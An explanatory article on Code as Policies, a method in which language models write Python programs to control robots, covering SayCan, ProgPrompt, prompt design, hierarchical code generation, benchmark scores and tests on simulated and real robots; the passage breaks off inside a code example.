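# Code as Policies: language models that write robot control programs

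## Everyday Robots, fixed skills and the case for writing code

Code as Policies is a method for controlling a robot with a language model, a neural network that continues text. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, the model writes a short Python program that should carry it out, and a computer runs the program on the robot. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) presented the method in *Code as Policies* and tried it on table-top arms and on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Instead of training a new network, they gave a few examples of robot programs to a model that could already write code.

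### How people program robots

A conventional robot program has three parts. Perception functions report what the robot senses, such as a can on the table and its position. Control primitives each make the robot do one thing, such as drive to a place, close the gripper or pick up a named object. The third part, which connects these, is called a policy in robotics, and it is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. A policy can be very short. One for clearing cans might be "while the detector finds a can on the table, get its position, pick it up and drop it in the bin."

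Normally an engineer writes those lines. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Google's announcement of the method, Liang and Zeng (2022) grant that hand-written programs can be expressive, but object that every new task needs new code from someone with the expertise to write it. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes restaurant robots that cook burgers and dosas by repeating the same steps in the same order. One program is enough for that kind of work. Relying on an expert for each new task is much less practical in a home, where people keep asking for different things.

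The main alternative is to let the robot learn. In end-to-end learning, a single network maps camera images, and perhaps an instruction, directly to movements, so nobody writes the policy. This requires a lot of data. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who ran Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, recalled in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* (2021) that in 2016 learning a simple grasp took the equivalent of four months of practice on one robot, and the grasp then worked 75% of the time. By 2021, with the help of simulation, a robot could learn to open doors with 90% success after less than a day of real-world practice, but this was only one task. For RT-1, a network that covered more than 700 tasks, Google's researchers used 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots, according to Byrne and Tan (2023) in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*. Recordings of robots performing tasks are much scarcer on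 the internet than text and video.

### Everyday Robots

Those 13 robots and the kitchen robot in *Code as Policies* came from Brøndmo's project, Everyday Robots. It began inside X, the laboratory for long-shot ideas at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and X announced it publicly in November 2019. Its robot had one arm on a wheeled base, a gripper, and cameras in its head. By November 2021, more than 100 prototypes were sorting waste, wiping café tables and opening meeting-room doors around Google's offices. At that time, the project was leaving X to become a separate company within Alphabet.

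Wired reported in February 2023 that Alphabet was shutting down Everyday Robots as part of a round of cuts that took about 12,000 jobs, according to *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023). The company had employed over 200 people. Part of the team and some of the technology went to Google Research. A later page from X, *Everyday Robots*, gives the destination as Google DeepMind's robotics group, probably because Google merged its AI laboratories in 2023, and adds that the hardware still supports research there.

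Brøndmo wrote in 2021 that nobody could script every way of picking up a cup of coffee, and so robots for everyday spaces "can't be programmed: they have to learn." His colleagues did not all agree. According to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), which draws on an essay Brøndmo wrote after the closure, some researchers expected the best short-term results from mixing trained networks with procedural instructions, while others, including Google co-founder Larry Page, wanted to go straight to end-to-end learning. Code as Policies takes the mixed approach. It partly answers Brøndmo's objection, because a model writes the programs on demand and engineers don't have to script each one. But the robot still needs a way to get the gripper around the cup, and Code as Policies usually relies on a ready-made control primitive for that.

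Code as Policies came from eight researchers at Robotics at Google, a research group in Google proper, not from Everyday Robots. They used an Everyday Robots machine in one test setting, the kitchen, and an ordinary industrial arm fixed at a table for their other physical demonstrations.

### Models that write code

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. If the training text includes a large amount of public source code, along with programmers' comments, the model learns to continue programs as well as prose. It can then often write a working function from a one-line description. OpenAI's Codex, which Liang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, was such a model.

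Few-shot prompting is the easiest way to apply such a model to a new task. The user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. For a robot, each example is an instruction, written as a Python comment, followed by the code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model writes a candidate program after it.

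A language model can also score text instead of writing it. Given an instruction and a candidate sentence, it computes the probability that the sentence comes next. Google's previous attempt to control a robot with a language model relied on scoring.

### SayCan

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented that system, SayCan, in April 2022. Its authors came from both Robotics at Google and Everyday Robots. They started from a simple failure. Tell a language model that you have spilled your drink and it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is sensible advice and no use to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot operate one. SayCan avoids this by never letting the model write a plan freely. The robot has a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a short label such as "find a sponge", a trained policy that performs it, and a value function, which is a second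 trained network that estimates whether the skill would succeed from the robot's present situation. The system then works in a loop:

1. The language model takes the instruction, plus any steps already completed, and gives every label on the list a probability of being the right next step.
2. The value functions take the current camera image and give every skill a probability of succeeding if the robot tried it now.
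3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot performs the skill with the largest product.
4. The system adds that skill's label to the text and starts again, until the winning label is "done".

In symbols, for an instruction $i$ and a state of the world $s$, the robot picks

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

where $\ell_\pi$ is the label of skill $\pi$ and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill completes. The product is justified if a failed skill makes no progress at all, and if the model's probability for a label is a fair estimate of how likely that skill is to help. The second assumption is a stretch (how likely a phrase is and how useful a step is are different things), but it works tolerably in practice.

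Suppose the robot has to fetch a sponge and none is in view. With invented numbers, the language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, while the value functions score them at 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the value function's low score outweighs the language model's high score for picking up a sponge that the robot hasn't found yet.

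The value functions came from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Human raters judged from video whether a skill had succeeded, and the reward was 1 if it had and 0 if it hadn't. A network that learns to predict this reward therefore estimates the skill's chance of success.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and human raters again judged the results. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of steps for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the planning rate in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. Replacing Google's PaLM language model with a smaller one, FLAN, lowered the planning rate to 70% and the completion rate to 61%. This suggested to the group that better language models would improve robots without further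 work on the robots themselves.

SayCan's 551 skills covered only seven kinds of action and 17 objects. It was easy to write the label and prompt example for a new skill, but the skill also needed a trained policy and a value function, which took more work. When the researchers added drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the manipulation policy kept failing when it had to chain several movements.

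### What a list of skills cannot express

Liang and colleagues object that in SayCan and similar planners, the language model picks the next skill but has no influence on how that skill runs. In their example, a robot is told to move a Coke can "a bit to the right". A planner that chooses from a list can obey only if somebody has already built a skill for that. Their program instead moves the gripper to the can until the can is in its grasp, closes the gripper, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to the sideways coordinate, moves there and lets go. The code states the distance as a number, which anyone can see and change.

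A second, subtler example is the difference between putting an apple down *on* an orange and putting it down *when* the robot sees an orange. Both tasks involve detecting an orange and making the same hand movement, but they connect the two differently. In the first, the orange's position is the target of the movement, while in the second, detecting the orange is the signal to begin. A programmer can easily write either one, by passing a coordinate to a function or by writing a loop that waits for a condition. On a list of skills, however, they are two separate entries, each needing its own data and training. "Move faster" and "push harder" raise the same difficulty, because they change how a skill runs without naming a new one.

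Adding a missing skill to SayCan's list works for any single instruction, but it is a poor way to cover the whole range of things people say. Distances, directions, speeds and conditions multiply, and the list would need an entry for each useful combination. A better argument for SayCan is that the list and its value functions provide some safety, because SayCan estimates whether the next step will work before the robot moves. Code as Policies has no built-in equivalent. Liang and Zeng acknowledge that the method assumes every instruction is feasible and offers no way to tell in advance whether the generated code will be useful.

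### The proposal, and a near neighbour

Jacky Liang, then a research intern, and seven colleagues proposed having the language model write the policy itself. Engineers still supply the perception functions and control primitives, and the model writes everything in between, including the loops, conditions, arithmetic and the numbers passed to each primitive. Five of the colleagues had also worked on SayCan: Andy Zeng, Brian Ichter, Karol Hausman, Fei Xia and Peng Xu. The other two were Pete Florence and Wenlong Huang. They put the paper online on 16 September 2022, and Google's blog post of 2 November described the work as an extension of SayCan. The conference version, *Code as Policies* (2023), appeared in May 2023 at ICRA, the IEEE's large annual robotics conference. Later researchers have treated it as the reference point for this approach. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, credits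 it with crystallising the idea that a generated program can be the robot's policy.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Southern California and NVIDIA, appeared in the same month, September 2022, and also gave a language model the robot's task in the form of a program. The bibliography of *ETA* (2026), a later paper on robot agents, lists both papers under the same ICRA meeting in London. A ProgPrompt prompt opens with import statements that name the actions the robot can perform, then lists the objects present, then gives a few complete example plans written as Python-like functions. The model writes the next function. Its plans also contain assertions, which check that a precondition holds and give a remedy if it doesn't. For example, before the robot grabs the salmon, the plan checks that the robot is close to it, and if it isn't, the robot goes to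 find it.

Singh and colleagues objected that SayCan's method of scoring every possible action becomes unwieldy when there are many actions and objects to combine. They also produced some of the cleaner early evidence that writing prompts as programs helps. They ran ten tasks five times each with GPT-3 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Plain English prompts never led to a fully completed task. Program-style prompts succeeded in 34% of runs with comments and assertions, and in 18% with both removed. Codex, which had extra training on code, reached 40%. The test was small, but the rise from zero to 18% came from changing little besides the format of the prompt.

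ProgPrompt and Code as Policies differ in how much detail the code controls. A ProgPrompt plan is a sequence of whole actions, such as grab, open or put in, applied to named objects. On the group's real arm, the only action available was to pick up one object and put it in or on another, and the assertions did not run because real-world sensing is uncertain. Code as Policies lets the model compute with positions and speeds and pass the results to the primitives. ProgPrompt could move the Coke can a bit to the right only if someone had first given it an action that accepts a distance and its example plans had shown the model how to choose that distance.

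## How an instruction becomes a running program

In Code as Policies, software appends an instruction to a prompt that engineers wrote in advance. The language model continues the text with Python code, a filter checks the code for a few forbidden expressions, and Python runs it. Once a robot has its perception functions and control primitives, most of the remaining work is writing the prompt.

### The prompt

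Liang and colleagues divide the prompt into hints and examples. The hints are mostly import statements, which in an ordinary Python program load functions from another file. In the prompt they load nothing and only show the model which functions it may call. The examples are the instruction-and-code pairs of few-shot prompting. A cut-down prompt in the paper's style might be:

```python
from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second

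objects = ['white cup', 'brown tray']
# shift the white cup to the left.
goal = get_pos('white cup') + [-0.3, 0]
put_first_on_second('white cup', goal)

objects = ['red block', 'blue bowl']
# move the red block a bit to the right.
```

The last comment is the new instruction. In the paper's version of this case, the model continued with the equivalent of:

```python
goal = get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]
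put_first_on_second('red block', goal)
```

The numbers in square brackets are distances along the table's two axes. The prompt included only one such shift, 0.3 to the left. The model reversed the sign for "right" and reduced the distance to 0.1 for "a bit" without being given a definition of either. The 0.1 is a plausible guess, so a user who wants exactly two centimetres has to specify that distance.

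When the language model writes the program, its only information about the scene is a list of object names, which engineers set beforehand in the paper's demonstrations. It receives no camera image. The program gets the objects' positions and sizes when it runs and calls the perception functions.

The prompts for real robots are longer. The main prompt for the table-top arm, copied in *tabletop_ui.py*, contains about thirty examples, several of which cover conversation rather than movement. In one, the request is to cut the bowls in half, and the code makes the robot reply that it can only move objects around. Such examples can steer the model towards turning down some kinds of request, though nothing tests whether a particular request is possible.

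The hints also affect the plan the model writes. In one example, the task is to trace a U shape on the floor. When the model had functions for moving up, right and back, it wrote three straight moves. When it had only "turn left" and "move forward", it put a 90-degree turn between the straight moves. Liang and colleagues call this ability to adapt brittle and say it fails when the functions are very different from those in the examples.

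Code as Policies' advice on prompt writing is mostly about consistency. If a variable called `point` has different types in different examples, the model's code becomes unreliable. Descriptive names also help. When the model wrote a controller for a simulated arm, it treated certain inputs as matrices only after `_mat` was added to their names. The form of an import matters too, because after `import function_name` the model may treat the function as a package and write `function_name.function_name()`.

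Code as Policies also says it is very important that the example code has no bugs. The copied table-top prompt breaks this rule at least twice. One instruction mentions a yellow bowl, but its code stacks a yellow block. Another example puts a bowl on a blue bowl that isn't in the list of objects. If the original file had the same errors, the model could evidently tolerate a few bad examples among many good ones.

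Most of the experiments used the Codex model code-davinci-002, the larger of the two that the group tried, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next piece of text is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely piece, so the same prompt should give the same program. Google's blog post, by Liang and Zeng, is a little misleading about which model was used. It opens with Google's PaLM and mentions OpenAI's models only in a chart caption, as "Davinci" and "Cushman".

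### Running the code

The system passes the generated text to `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs a string as code, along with two dictionaries. The first holds every function the program may call, so the program needs no import statements. The second starts empty and collects the variables and functions the program creates. If a program has to return an answer, the model follows the examples in its prompt and writes code that stores the answer in a variable named `ret_val`, which the system reads after the program runs.

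The system can also add each instruction and its code to the end of the prompt, so that the model can interpret later instructions such as "undo that". Each addition takes up some of the model's limited input space. According to the notes for the group's online simulator, *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo*, the model may begin to ignore the early examples after ten or more instructions in a row.

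### Programs that call other programs

The input limit also makes it hard to fit examples of everything into one prompt, so the group wrote several prompts with one job each. The table-top arm had five: a main one for the person's instruction, three for turning phrases into object names, positions or answers to questions, and one for writing missing functions. In an article for Last Week in AI, Liang explains that language models tend to do better when a prompt covers a single type of task.

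Function calls connect these programs, and the arguments are ordinary phrases. The main program might contain `parse_obj('the left most block')`, which Python treats as a normal function call. When the call runs, the system puts the phrase in a second prompt as a comment, the model writes another short program, and Python runs that program and returns the name of a block. The robot may be halfway through a task when this happens.

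Some loops can run without querying the model again. For example, a program that nudges the red block right while its x-coordinate is smaller than the bowl's can read both positions directly. But a loop that calls `parse_obj` sends the model a new query on every pass. According to the project page for *Code as Policies*, the long pauses in its videos come mostly from OpenAI's query times and rate limits.

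In a test by Liang and colleagues, the model answered spatial questions, such as which block is leftmost, more accurately when it wrote code than when it worked out the answer itself from a list of coordinates. The test had 51 questions, 28 asking for an object and 23 for a set of coordinates. The model got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it first reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code and Python worked out the answer. The difference was largest for coordinates, where the three scores were 30%, 48% and 100%. A language model is still needed to interpret the instruction, for example to work out that a "sea-colored block" is blue, but Python can do calculations such as finding the smallest number in a list.

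### Functions that do not exist yet

The model can also call a function that nobody has written. Normally this would crash the program. Hierarchical code generation fills the gap before the program runs:

1. Python parses the generated code into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program in which software can find each function call.
2. The system looks for calls to functions that don't exist in the program's scope.
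3. It gives each missing call to the function-writing prompt, and the model writes a definition.
4. It searches the body of the new function in the same way, and continues until nothing is missing.

The search is depth-first, so the system finishes everything one missing function needs before moving to the next. The new functions stay available to later programs.

The person writing the prompt can thus leave details out of the examples, but the model must then infer what a function should do from little more than its name and arguments. In one case it correctly guessed that `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returns the smallest and largest x and y coordinates of a box around an object, although the prompt never specified this. A misleading name could lead the model to write a function that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing.

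### A worked example

The paper combines all of this in one table-top task. The robot has to keep moving blocks to the right for as long as they have an area above 0.2 and lie left of the red bowl. Slightly shortened, the main program is:

```python
names = parse_obj('blocks left of the red bowl with area above 0.2')
while len(names) > 0:
    for name in names:
        put_first_on_second(name, get_pos(name) + [0.1, 0])
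    names = parse_obj('blocks left of the red bowl with area above 0.2')
```

The main program contains no geometry except the step of 0.1. The call to `parse_obj` makes the model write a second program, which does the selecting:

```python
blocks = ['red block', 'blue block']
bowl_x = get_pos('red bowl')[0]
left = [b for b in blocks if get_pos(b)[0] < bowl_x]
ret_val = get_objs_bigger_than_area_th(left, 0.2)
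```

The function in the last line is missing. The hints in the `parse_obj` prompt import it by name, but no engineer ever implemented it. The model therefore writes it, and in doing so calls another missing function, `get_obj_bbox_area`, which it writes next:

```python
def get_objs_bigger_than_area_th(names, threshold):
    return [n for n in names if get_obj_bbox_area(n) > threshold]

def get_obj_bbox_area(name):
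    x1, y1, x2, y2 = get_obj_bbox_xyxy(name)
    return (x2 - x1) * (y2 - y1)
```

The search stops there, because `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` is a ready-made perception function. The work divides up as follows:

| Code | Who writes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Main program | The model, on receiving the instruction | Repeats the moves until no block qualifies |
| Program behind `parse_obj` | The model, at every call | Turns the description into a list of names |
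| `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th` | The model, when first needed | Keeps the blocks above the size limit |
| `get_obj_bbox_area` | The model, when first needed | Multiplies width by height |
| `get_pos`, `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` | Engineers | Report positions and outlines |
| `put_first_on_second` | Engineers | Picks up a block and puts it down |

As an invented example, suppose the red bowl is at x = 0.5. The red block has an area of 0.25 and starts at x = 0.25, and the blue block has an area of 0.1 and is at x = 0.3. Both blocks are left of the bowl, but the blue one is too small, so `parse_obj` returns only the red block. The robot moves it to 0.35. The next two checks also return the red block, and the robot moves it to 0.45 and then 0.55. The block is now right of the bowl, so the fourth check returns an empty list and the loop ends.

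Those three moves take seven queries to the model: one for the main program, four for `parse_obj` and two for the missing functions. The four `parse_obj` queries have identical wording, so at temperature 0 the model should write the same selection program each time. The answer changes only because the program reads the positions again on each run. Storing the program and rerunning it would have saved three queries.

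### Tests on coding problems

To test whether hierarchy helps, the group wrote RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 small robotics-themed programming problems. One asks for a function that finds points between a start and an end, and another asks for a simple controller. The model gets a function's name and arguments but no description, and it may call functions that don't exist yet. The score is the pass rate, the share of problems for which the generated code passes human-written tests. In the results, "flat" means the model had to write each solution without calling undefined functions.

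| Model | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 3% | 5% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 68% | 84% |
| Codex, smaller (cushman) | 54% | 57% |
| Codex, larger (davinci) | 81% | 95% |

The larger Codex model's rise from 81% to 95% means it solved five more problems, 35 instead of 30. Hierarchy helped most on problems that needed longer or more deeply nested code than the code in the examples. The smaller Codex model solved just one more problem overall and did worse on some types, so a model apparently has to write code fairly well before it can benefit from splitting a task up. The test is small, and the same people designed both the method and the problems.

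HumanEval, a general test that OpenAI introduced with Codex, gives a less flattering picture. It has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a description and hidden tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, then, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out,

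$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a single attempt this is simply $c/n$, averaged over the problems. The abstract of *Code as Policies* advertises a score of 39.8%, then a record. That figure is for single samples at temperature 0.8, where chance plays a large part. The robots ran at temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, and there the scores were higher:

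| What the model received | Temperature 0 | Single samples at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 45.7% | 34.9% |
| Two ordinary examples first | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| Two examples, one calling an undefined function | 53.0% | 39.8% |

At temperature 0, adding two ordinary examples to the prompt raises the score by 4.9 points, and making the examples hierarchical adds another 2.4, for a total gain of 7.3. The model solved 75 problems without examples, 83 with ordinary examples, and 87 with hierarchical ones. About two thirds of the gain at temperature 0 therefore comes from adding examples. For single samples, about two thirds comes from making them hierarchical, which adds 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 from adding examples.

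Even the smaller share is hard to credit to hierarchy itself. The model produced code with undefined functions on only 6.5% of the problems, or about 11 of them. On those, the flat versions succeeded 44% of the time and the hierarchical version 56%. That 12-point gain raises the total score by only about 0.8 points, or roughly one problem. The rest of the improvement must have come from problems where the model never used hierarchy. The changed example may have altered the model's code in some other way, or the difference may have been luck. RoboCodeGen is better evidence for the method because the flat version there also had example prompts and the gain was much larger.

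All these scores are now of historical interest. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes HumanEval as relatively easy by 2025 standards. A stricter version, HumanEval+, adds around 764 tests to each of the same problems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five attempts at every HumanEval+ problem, and the model solved 96.95% at least once and 88.41% all five times. GPT-6 Astra did best of the OpenAI models tested. Much harder tests have also become outdated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing that test of software engineering because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions.

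Writing a short, correct function is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to programming robots. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, identifies physical grounding as the central difficulty, because code works with discrete symbols while a robot must handle contact, calibration and safety. RoboCodeGen can't measure this difficulty, since a function can pass all the benchmark's tests without any robot moving.

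### The check before execution

Code as Policies has one automatic safeguard between the model and the robot. Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no names beginning with a double underscore, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`. Imports could give the program access to files or the network. Double-underscore names can give it access to Python's internals, and `exec` and `eval` would let it run unchecked code.

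These precautions are sensible for protecting a computer, but they don't restrict how the robot moves. In one of the paper's first examples, the instruction is to move rightwards until the robot sees an apple. The generated loop sets a sideways speed of 0.1 for as long as the detector finds no apple. The loop contains nothing forbidden, so it passes the checks. If there is no apple, or the detector misses it, the loop never ends. If the speed is in metres per second, the robot covers six metres in a minute unless something stops it. Even if the detector finds an apple, the code doesn't set the speed back to zero, so whether the robot halts depends on how an engineer wrote the speed function.

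The block example has a similar weakness. If the gripper keeps failing to lift the red block, the block stays left of the bowl and the program tries again forever. A limit on running time would stop the program in both cases, but it wouldn't prevent a program that finishes quickly from doing damage. For instance, the pick-and-place primitive in the group's simulator doesn't check for collisions, so a reasonable-looking coordinate can drive one block into another on a crowded table.

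Liang and Zeng warned that generated programs may cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware unless a person checks them each time. The main program is only part of the code to check. The model writes the programs behind `parse_obj` after the robot has started, so a careful reviewer would have to stop the robot at each query and read the new code.

Liang and Zeng propose putting bounds on the control primitives that the system can use. Engineers could cap the speed in the apple example or fence off part of the room, and the limits would hold whatever the model wrote. These limits wouldn't stop an endless loop, but a slow robot in a fenced area can do less harm. They add that new combinations of known primitives need more work before anyone can treat them as equally safe. For example, a robot may be able to lift a full cup or turn quickly without trouble, but not do both at once. In his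 own article, Liang went further and wrote that such systems were unlikely to be trusted in real products until someone found a reliable way to test and bound what the model writes.

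## What the robot tests showed

Liang and colleagues demonstrated Code as Policies on real robots but measured success rates for robot tasks only in simulation, with an arm moving coloured blocks. They explain that open-ended tasks are hard to score and that they had no comparable system to measure against. For the real robots, including the one in the kitchen, the evidence is a list of instructions with videos and the generated code.

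### The simulated table

The simulated robot was a UR5e industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper, which worked with blocks and bowls in ten colours. The group ran each of 14 tasks 50 times per condition, with a new random arrangement every time. Eight tasks came from earlier work at Google, including *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022). Most of these take several moves, such as stacking all the blocks or putting each block in the bowl of its own colour, but one is a single pick-and-place. The group added six tasks that depend on spatial relations, such as picking up the second block from the left or arranging the blocks in a diagonal line.

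Eight tasks, five multi-step and three spatial, counted as "seen", and the prompt contained one worked example of each. The other six were "unseen". The group also divided the words that fill in an instruction. Blue, red, green, orange and yellow were seen colours, while pink, cyan, brown, grey and purple were unseen. "Left", "closest" and "a little" were seen, while "right", "farthest" and "a lot" were unseen. "Unseen" means absent from the prompt, or from the training data of a competing robot network, although Codex's own training data certainly included words such as "pink".

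The competing network was CLIPort (Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, 2021). It takes an instruction and an overhead image with colour and depth, scores every pixel as a place to pick something up, and then scores the places to put it down. It learns by imitation, and Liang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 demonstrations. Their other baseline was a language model that received a few examples and wrote its plan in sentences instead of code.

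The table shows average success rates in per cent. The group did not run the sentence planner on the spatial tasks because it thought such planners could not handle precise positions.

| Tasks | Words | CLIPort with stop signal | CLIPort without it | Sentence planner | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, multi-step | Seen | 78.8 | 18.4 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Seen, multi-step | Unseen | 36.8 | 8.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
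| Unseen, multi-step | Unseen | 0 | 0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Seen, spatial | Seen | 97.3 | 57.3 | – | 89.3 |
| Seen, spatial | Unseen | 0 | 0 | – | 73.3 |
| Unseen, spatial | Unseen | 1.3 | 0 | – | 62.0 |

New words alone did not affect how well Code as Policies did on the multi-step tasks. It did worse on new tasks, though these may also be harder. The researchers never tested the new tasks with familiar words or with an example in the prompt, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the new words, the tasks being new, or their difficulty.

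### How fair was the comparison with CLIPort?

CLIPort chooses one pick and one place at a time and has no way to detect when a task is finished. For the main results, the simulator ended each run as soon as the blocks were in the right arrangement. Without that signal, CLIPort made ten moves and the researchers scored the final arrangement. Its success at stacking familiar blocks fell from 98% to 4%, presumably because the arm kept moving blocks after it had built the stack. Neither score deserves much weight, because the higher one depends on information that a real robot wouldn't have and the lower one largely reflects the lack of a stopping rule.

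Although the stop signal helped CLIPort, Code as Policies had an advantage in perception. CLIPort had to find the blocks in an image, while Code as Policies called a scripted detector that returned the objects' names and locations. In a simulator, such a detector can take positions straight from the simulation, so it probably never missed a block or gave the generated programs a wrong location. If CLIPort fails with a pink block, the test can't show whether it failed to recognise the block or failed to connect the instruction with the right movement. Code as Policies faced only a version of the second problem.

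CLIPort's deficit on familiar multi-step tasks also comes almost entirely from one task, putting blocks in matching bowls, where it succeeded only 12% of the time. On the other four tasks it averaged 95.5%, against 96.5% for Code as Policies, and on the familiar spatial tasks it scored higher. With the stop signal, the two were about equally good at most of the tasks CLIPort was trained on.

The better argument for Code as Policies is that it needed little new data. It used one worked example per task, while CLIPort used thousands of demonstrations, although Code as Policies also relied on a language model that OpenAI had already trained at great expense. It could also attempt new tasks, on which CLIPort almost always failed. This is unsurprising because CLIPort had learned to imitate at most eight tasks, which gave it little basis for performing others. Its failure is therefore weak evidence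 about networks trained on hundreds of tasks.

### Code against sentences

The sentence planner is a more useful comparison because it also used a language model with a few examples and differed mainly in the form of its output. Code as Policies averaged 10 to 16 points higher than the planner in each of the three multi-step conditions.

Nearly all of that lead comes from instructions that mention a corner or side of the table. Code as Policies reports 13 pairs of scores for the two systems on multi-step tasks. Four pairs are for tasks that involve corners or sides, such as "put all the blocks in different corners", and on those the planner averaged 51% and code 93%. On the other nine, which involve only blocks and bowls, the planner averaged about 96% and code about 94%. Writing code helped when the robot needed a position other than that of a named object, but the planner's sentences worked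 just as well when the robot only needed to know which object goes on which.

Code as Policies compared writing code with step-by-step reasoning in words on 51 spatial questions. Code scored 98% and reasoning in words scored 58%. Reasoning in words scored 68% when the model had to choose an object, such as the block closest to the blue bowl. It did worse when the model had to calculate positions, such as three points along a line between two bowls, and every coordinate had to be within a centimetre of the correct value. The two methods could also be combined, but the paper didn't test that.

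### Where the programs failed

On one task, putting blocks in bowls of *mismatched* colours, Code as Policies succeeded 60% of the time and the planner, which writes its steps as sentences, 92%. With 50 runs, a system whose true success rate is 60% could easily score anywhere from the high 40s to the low 70s, but a gap of 32 points is much too large to dismiss as chance. The planner may have done better because it can just list acceptable pairs, such as the pink block and the cyan bowl. If the model instead writes a general rule for pairing blocks with bowls, the rule has to avoid a match every time, and a small mistake in it spoils the arrangement.

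The lowest score, 38%, was for picking up a block and placing it "a lot" to the "bottom" or "right" of a bowl. This result is awkward because the paper promotes the model's ability to choose sensible numbers for vague phrases, as in moving a can "a bit to the right". The low score could partly reflect how the scoring program defined "a lot", since there is no correct distance for the model to calculate. Still, this test is the closest the paper comes to measuring that ability on a robot task, and the result gives little reason for confidence in it.

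Changing a few words also lowered success rates on some familiar spatial tasks. Code as Policies picked up the first or second block from the top or left and put it in the right place 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time for the third or fourth block from the bottom or right. Counting from the opposite end requires reversing the order of the sorted positions, which is easy to get wrong. Even with familiar words, Code as Policies found the block on a given side of a bowl only 72% of the time, while CLIPort with its stop signal did so 100% of the time.

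All of these figures probably describe conditions with little noise. Huang and colleagues used the same eight multi-step tasks in *Inner Monologue*, but they added random errors to the camera image, to the choice of where to pick and place, and to the final placement. Their planner, which wrote sentences and received a list of objects, stacked all the blocks in only 4% of runs. Telling it which parts of the task were complete raised that to 26%. The sentence planner in the Code as Policies test stacked familiar blocks 94% of the time. The two planners used different components, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the added errors. Still, Liang and colleagues report no test with such errors, and a program that assumes every move succeeds would be vulnerable to them.

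### The office kitchen

The kitchen demonstrations used an Everyday Robots machine with a seven-joint arm and a camera that measures depth as well as colour. Engineers gave the generated programs about a dozen functions to call. `goto_loc` drives to a place on a predefined list, such as the table, and `goto_pos` drives to a coordinate. Both use the robot's own motion planner, so the model doesn't have to plan a route around furniture. `pick_obj` runs a scripted grasp on an object the robot can currently see. Other functions put the object down, report the robot's position and direction, list visible objects and speak a sentence.

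The programs located objects with ViLD, an "open-vocabulary" detector. It searches an image for whatever matches a written description, whereas ordinary detectors recognise only a fixed set of categories. ViLD returns a box around the object and marks its pixels. Software then combines those pixels with depth measurements to calculate where the object is in the room.

The robot received five navigation instructions:

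- Move in a 3-by-2-metre rectangle around the office chair.
- Do it again, but with the rectangle rotated 45 degrees clockwise.
- Go around the barstool in a 1.5-metre square as many times as needed, check at each step for a banana, and stop only on seeing one.
- Follow the convex hull of the chairs, meaning the tightest outline without inward bends that encloses them all.
- Go back and forth between the table and the countertop three times.

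These instructions are good evidence for using code. The rectangle and the outline require geometry, the banana instruction requires a loop with a condition, and "do it again" requires reusing the earlier path. SayCan had no practical way to express most of these with its list of skills.

The seven manipulation instructions required the robot to move only three objects: a water bottle, a Coke can and an apple. One instruction asked how many snacks were on the table. Another asked the robot to fetch the bottle from the desk and put it at the centre of a group of fruits on the table, which requires finding the fruits and calculating a point between them. The other five formed a single sequence about sorting rubbish.

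In the sorting sequence, a person first identified the compost, recycling and landfill bins, one at a time. The person then told the robot that the can and the apple were on the table, and finally asked it to put them in their corresponding bins. The generated code in *Code as Policies*, condensed, with shorter variable names and without the spoken replies and the landfill bin, amounts to:

```python
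# the person introduces the compost bin
compost_pos, compost_angle = get_robot_pos_and_angle()

# the person introduces the recycling bin
recycle_pos, recycle_angle = get_robot_pos_and_angle()

# the person says where the two objects are
can_place = 'table'
apple_place = 'table'

# the person asks for both to be thrown away
goto_loc(can_place)
pick_obj('coke can')
goto_pos(recycle_pos, angle=recycle_angle)
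place_at_obj('recycle bin')
goto_loc(apple_place)
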